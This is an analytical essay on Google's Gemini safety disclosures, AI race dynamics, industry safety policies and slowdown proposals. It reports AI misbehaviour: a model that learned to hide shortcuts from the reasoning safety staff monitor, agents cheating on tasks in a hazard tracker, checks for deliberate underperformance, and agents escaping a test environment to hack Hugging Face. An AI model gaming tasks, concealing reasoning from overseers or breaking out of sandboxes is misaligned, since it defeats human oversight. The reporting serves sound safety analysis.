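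OpenAI's disclosure record looks better when only flagship models are compared. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, which probably put it outside the White House commitment. But OpenAI also advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's danger threshold. Kahn and Nolan point out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. According to TIME, OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, had also gone 22 days without a safety report that February, as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

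Bankston saw Google's thin model card as a sign of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. Competition probably contributed, but OpenAI and Anthropic faced it too and published model cards with their flagship models. Google's rule of publishing full documentation only with the finished product was a more direct cause of its delay. The rule did more harm once Google began using experimental releases to get its best model to the public quickly.

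### What had changed by Gemini 4

Google became more open about its testers after the dispute. In December 2025, three months after the lawmakers' letter, it named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as partners in testing Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google also changed the order of release with Gemini 4 Argon, giving the model to vetted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026 and to everyone 13 days later. Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reports that Google was also taking part in the Trump administration's voluntary process for access to models before release. Google told Mills that wider access would follow additional testing. This order gives a government a chance to examine a model before the public gets it, which the British institute did not have with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But because the process is voluntary, a company can leave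 it when taking part becomes inconvenient.

A staged release lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. The defenders used Argon without its usual guardrails, so safety during those 13 days depended on how well Google had vetted them. Thirteen days is also a short time to repair hospital software, because updates often need testing before anyone can install them.

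Google also had a commercial reason to announce Argon early, because it could advertise the model's results while most people were still waiting for access, as it had done with Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023. Gemini 4 Carbon later spent 13 days in restricted access, as Argon had. That may be a coincidence, or Google may have worked to a fixed schedule rather than waiting for particular test results.

Google disclosed much more than it had in 2025. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* runs to more than 90 pages. It has separate sections on outside testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, for cybersecurity and for harmful manipulation. Google also checked whether the model recognised tests or deliberately did badly in them.

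*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), posted on the day of public access, disclosed a training mistake. Google had penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning, which safety staff read for signs of cheating. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had partly learned to leave evidence of shortcuts out of its reasoning. A company concerned only with its image would have had little reason to publish this, and other developers can use it to avoid the same mistake.

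California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Before or when they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law counts a model as deployed when a developer makes it available to others for use, so a release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would be covered even if it was labelled "experimental".

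Google's timely report on Argon is therefore weak evidence that the company had become more willing to disclose, since a late report could have broken the law. It is less clear whether the duty already applied on 30 September, because SB 53 exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The law also sets no minimum time for testing, so a company can comply with a same-day report on rushed tests.

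### Whether a rival's conduct can lower the safeguards

All three companies have safety policies that address what happens if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in an update to its Preparedness Framework. It said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. Its own safeguards would also have to remain "more protective than the other AI developer". These conditions are stricter than Kahn and Nolan's description suggests, which is that OpenAI could consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one.

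The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework was looser. Google wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It did not promise to announce if it decided against adopting them for that reason, or to stay ahead of the least careful company.

In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world could be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

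These policies keep changing. Google revised its framework in September 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. The 2025 wording is therefore not a reliable guide to what each company would do now.

The argument behind the clauses is reasonable but incomplete. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, blocking that help in another protects few people. But each company decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are worse than its own, and it needs good information to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic had no model card to consult for three weeks after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Late disclosure by one company can give the others a reason to suspect that its safeguards are weak and to relax their own rules.

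### Cheating rates and release speed

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios. The results seem to be a more direct measure of the effects of rushed releases.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
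| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A short release schedule does not by itself explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating rate. Google released 3.8 Flash 20 days after the previous Flash model, but it released Neon only eight days after opening Carbon to the public, and Neon cheated about one-eighth as often as 3.8 Flash.

The two Gemini models also differ in size, price and training, any of which could affect how often a model cheats. Gray Swan measured how the finished models behaved, not how long each company had tested them or what it knew at launch. A company might have found the cheating before launch and released the model anyway, or missed it after months of testing. To measure the effect of rushed testing, researchers would need to compare otherwise similar models and know how long each was tested. The companies do not publish testing times in a form that would allow this comparison.

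## Whether Gemini's progress intensified the race

The claim that Gemini made the AI race more dangerous assumes that a stronger Google narrowed the leading company's margin and led it to release its next model sooner. It also assumes that the company's staff then had less time for safety tests, and that other companies cut their own testing to keep up. If safety testing wasn't reduced, Gemini may have sped up launches without making them less safe.

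### The argument and the replies to it

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes companies that promise to be careful but risk losing customers and market share if they slow down alone. They might all be better off if they cooperated, yet each has a reason not to. Google DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis shares the worry. At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the top AI laboratories.

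Felstead and Hassabis were talking about the industry, not Gemini. The researcher Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when leaving the field in September 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Kevin Bankston complained about a race to the bottom when discussing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not discuss the model's effect on other companies.

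The best evidence that Gemini in particular intensified the race is the code red OpenAI declared after Gemini 3. Google had clearly narrowed OpenAI's lead, but it is disputed whether OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 earlier than planned, and OpenAI has not published how long its safety tests took. There is no evidence that another company then cut its own tests.

A common reply to such arguments is that leapfrogging is normal competition, but the rivalry could be normal and still be unsafe, because a dangerous AI model can harm people who never bought it. Leapfrogging does bring customers better and cheaper models, and Hassabis agrees that it speeds up the benefits of AI.

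Google could have made the race faster even though it joined late. It opened a chatbot to the public only after ChatGPT appeared, so one can argue that OpenAI started the race, which matters for assigning blame.

The strongest objection to the claim that Gemini intensified the race is that other rivals would have supplied the pressure anyway. OpenAI had already declared code reds over DeepSeek and Anthropic. Between February and September 2026, when Google was behind, OpenAI still released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released its Mythos and Fable models. If Gemini had been driving the race, both companies could have slowed down. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026). Gemini probably added to the pressure on OpenAI in late 2025, but the race continued without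 a leading Gemini model.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the psychology of such a race in an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company racing against one competitor. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

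Unsafe development also earned more points in the short run. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players didn't know when the game would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

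A winner risked a setback that could wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would influence their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. The difference between 56% and 64% was about a third of a standard deviation.

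The rival's previous move was a much better predictor. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people copy a rival's unsafe choices more strongly than the idea that they act unsafely because they have fallen behind.

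Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the results need a new test. The experiment also cannot show how people would have behaved without competition, because every player had a rival. A setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an accident with a frontier model could hurt everyone.

### Google's record as a test

Google's record seems at first sight to contradict the idea that companies take more risks when they are behind. Its clearest lapse came in March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and that model put Google ahead. After Google fell behind in 2026, it released its next flagship late but with a safety report.

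This is weak evidence against the theory, because the delay was not a sign of caution. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it still did too poorly on some coding benchmarks. A company that holds back a model for that reason may be in as much of a hurry as before. By the time of Gemini 4, California law also required a safety report at release.

The 2025 lapse is also hard to classify as the conduct of a leader or a laggard. Google was still catching up when it decided to release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a report, but it led the user rankings once the model was out.

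The possibility that the companies copied each other fits the dates somewhat better. Between February and April 2025, OpenAI released a product without a safety report, then Google did, and then OpenAI did again. But neither company mentioned the other's conduct in its explanation, and three releases in about ten weeks are too few to rule out coincidence.

### When rivals would slow down by themselves

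Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use game theory in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* to ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow AI development without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses how fast to improve its AI, from a full pause to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than that top speed. There is no danger while the more capable company's AI is at or below the threshold. While it is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits.

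The companies race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a company in the lead could do better by slowing down for a while. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium.

A simple case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each unit of a company's own capability raises its profits at a rate of 2, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a rate of 1. The companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, safety rises at half of top speed, and the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant 0.9. The companies start level, exactly on the threshold.

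If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1, and the race is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 times current profit to each of them. If both go slowly enough to be safe, profits grow half as fast but no disaster can happen, which is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5) = 0.400, so both would rather go slowly. However, a company that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by slowing down, because the rival's model alone creates the danger. With these numbers, the companies can end up either both racing or both going slowly whenever the disaster rate is between 0.5 and 1.0.

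Now suppose that the companies are level but already above the threshold. They can pause until safety catches up, or keep racing.

| Distance above the threshold | Chance of disaster during the pause | Value of pausing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5% | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.06 | 10% | 0.346 | 0.345 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.322 | 0.345 |

In the model, both companies pause up to a distance of about 0.062 and race beyond it. During a long pause, their profits don't grow and their existing AI systems remain dangerous, so waiting eventually does them more harm than good. If real companies reason like this, they are most likely to agree to a pause early, when the danger is still small.

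In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, restraint is harder to sustain when companies can see a rival's progress only once it deploys a model. With the numbers above, restraint can last only if the delay between building and deploying a model is less than about 0.61 units of time. If the delay is longer, a company that cheats can build too large a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who track unreleased models could help rivals notice sooner.

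In the model, a company that is behind always races, but its catching up adds no danger because the risk depends only on the most capable AI system. A smaller gap can even make the leader more willing to wait, because it has less of a lead to lose. This contradicts the argument against Gemini, which assumes that a smaller lead makes the leader hurry. But the model leaves out third companies, such as Anthropic or Moonshot, and treats a careless laggard's system as no more dangerous than a careful one's. It also assumes that both companies know where the safety threshold is, which nobody does for real AI systems.

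### What the competitors proposed

In July 2026 Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, described the industry as "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American standards body that would test frontier models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, through which the US securities industry polices its own brokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay most of the costs, and independent experts would sit on the board.

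At first, the companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before a company could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough. Hassabis wrote "up to", which makes 30 days a maximum, although Kahn describes the review period as "at least 30 days". Under Hassabis's wording, a company could submit its model a few days before launch and still comply with the voluntary version.

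Without such a procedure, the US government had just used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the start, while OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum.

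Amodei went further on 12 September and called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted more time between major advances, not a halt. Amodei cited, among other examples, an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Cheng (2026) lists the steps he proposed in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. Companies would admit outside evaluators, those in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to bring in authoritarian countries.

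Altman agreed the same day and promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Hassabis was more guarded, writing, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). He did not say how much slower Google would go.

Enforcement is the obvious difficulty. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told the press that Hassabis's plan needed a clear route from voluntary to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met them. FINRA's record is not encouraging. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokerages as "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it.

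Antitrust law may also hinder companies that want to slow down together, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if they would win.

Chinese developers are a harder problem. Amodei conceded that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Kimi K3 suggests this lead was already short in July. Hassabis's rules would cover Chinese companies that want American customers, but not a model that a government builds for its own military.

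Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies. Axios points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a certification process, while startups do not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would spare most startups but not one that is about to catch up. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

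Google had its own interest in a slower race. It was behind when Hassabis published his plan and when he endorsed Amodei's, so a delay for everyone would have hurt its rivals more than Google. But Amodei and Altman, whose companies were ahead, supported similar measures, so a company's position in the race does not by itself explain its views.

### OpenAI's pause and the Argon launch

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, beginning eight days after Altman endorsed a slower pace. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI attributed the pause to a security incident in which a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to its first partners on 30 September, the day before the pause ended.

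There is little evidence that Google took advantage of the pause or that OpenAI ended it because of Argon, although the timing makes both seem possible. Google was months late with a new flagship, so it had good reason to launch as soon as it could. It might still have chosen the exact day with OpenAI in mind, but a restricted release to cybersecurity partners was a poor way to win over OpenAI's customers. OpenAI changed its security before it resumed, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. That work explains the length of the pause at least as well as Google's launch does.

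OpenAI's eleven-day pause during a close race counts against the strongest version of the racing argument, which holds that no company can stop while its rivals continue. But OpenAI paused after an incident, not to let safety research catch up. Google's releases showed no sign of the slowdown that Hassabis had endorsed. Google released Argon 18 days after his statement, and more Gemini 4 models soon followed.
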